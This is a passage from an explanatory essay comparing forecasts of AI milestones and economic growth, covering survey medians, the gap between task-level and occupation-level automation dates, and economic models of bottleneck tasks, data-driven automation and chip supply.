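Forecasts of AI often seem further apart than they are because they describe different events. The table lists median forecasts for several events. The last two medians come from Grace's late-2023 survey of AI researchers. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reports the answers of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

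| End point | Forecaster | Median |
|---|---|---|
| A superhuman AI researcher | AI Futures Project, November 2026 | 2027 |
| AI matters more than people to the whole industrial stack | Cotra, April 2026 | Mid-2032 |
| Full automation of remote work | Erdil, April 2025 | About 2045 |
| AI beats 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | Forecasting Research Institute panel | 2047 (superforecasters), 2050 (experts) |
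| Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers | 2116 |

The panel's dates are conditional on the event happening this century, so its unconditional medians would be later. The panel's standard is also very demanding, because AI could do most office work well years before it beat the best tenth of professionals in the last occupation on the list.

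Comparing rows is more useful when the forecasts come from the same group, because different forecasters disagree about how fast AI will progress overall. For example, Cotra expects AI to be more important than people in mining and manufacturing about 15 years before the panel expects it to master office work, even though mining is not considered easier for a language model. Within a single group, the largest gap between end points is in the researchers' survey.

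The survey's 2047 date was for "high-level machine intelligence", which covers every task, and its 2116 date was for "full automation of labor", which covers every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet the dates are 69 years apart, even though both questions were about what would be feasible rather than what firms would adopt. The researchers may have thought of nurses and plumbers when they read "occupation", and of things that computers do when they read "task". Or they may have felt that a job is more than its listed tasks, which would be a version of the bottleneck argument. Either way, such a large gap between the answers to two similar questions makes both dates doubtful.

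Economic growth is a third end point. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, skilled forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but economic growth of only 2.5 per cent a year, half a percentage point above the usual medium-run forecast.

People's expectations about AI seem to imply more growth than they forecast when asked directly. Korinek and colleagues asked 10,980 American adults what AI would be able to do by 2030, how widely people would use it and how much time it would save. Instead of asking for a growth rate, they put the answers through their model, and the median result was 5.3 per cent. Direct forecasts may be lower because people underestimate what their own expectations imply, or because they allow for obstacles that the model leaves out.

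### Do high wages remove bottlenecks?

A bottleneck task becomes valuable because it is scarce, so companies should invest in automating it. In the production function, with an elasticity of 0.5 and half of all tasks free, the remaining tasks earn all the income. If displaced workers stay idle, output doubles and goes to half of the original workforce. If they move to the remaining tasks, output quadruples and goes to everyone. Pay per worker quadruples in both cases. A robot that costs $60 an hour would lose money replacing someone who earns $20, but would make money once the wage reached $80. With 80 per cent of tasks free, the wage rises 25-fold.

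The incentive to remove bottlenecks also applies to gaps in data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which machines improve as they gather data. When tasks are complements, investment flows towards those with little data, and automation keeps rising. When tasks can easily replace each other, investment can instead concentrate on those that already have plenty of data and leave the others alone. So when the elasticity of substitution between tasks is low, each bottleneck limits output more, but companies also have more reason to remove it.

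In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) separates bottleneck work, such as producing energy and food, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality, which doesn't have to expand for the economy to keep growing. If AI can do any work given enough compute, and compute grows without limit, the economy eventually automates all the bottleneck work. People may keep some of the supplementary work, but this doesn't hold back growth, so a task that people always do is not necessarily a bottleneck.

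This result assumes that computers can control machines well enough to do every physical task with a finite amount of compute. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) drops that assumption. If even one essential physical task is impossible to automate, people remain necessary however much compute there is. If every task can be automated but some require a great deal of compute, people remain necessary only while compute is limited. Robots can already do household jobs under remote control, so a permanently impossible task seems unlikely, and the second case is the more realistic worry. Neither paper's result shows how many years automation would take.

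Jones and Tonetti's slow forecast already accounts for part of the argument that investment will ease bottlenecks, because firms in their model switch to machines as soon as machines are cheaper. But in the model, a fixed share of income goes to research, and each discovery improves machines at every task by the same proportion, so companies cannot respond to expensive laundry by investing more in laundry robots. Letting them do so would probably speed up growth, but the size of the effect depends on how fast research responds to money.

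Driving is a discouraging example because it has been slow to automate despite the potential profits. The evidence from the boom in AI chips is more mixed. Wiblin reports that AI and cloud companies are investing perhaps $600 billion in 2026, and that demand is strong enough to raise the price of old chips. Yet the machines that print advanced chips, the industry's scarcest equipment, are so hard to build that their number is growing by only about 20 per cent a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase takes almost 13 years. Despite this shortage, the chip industry has found ways to triple the world's available computing power every year.
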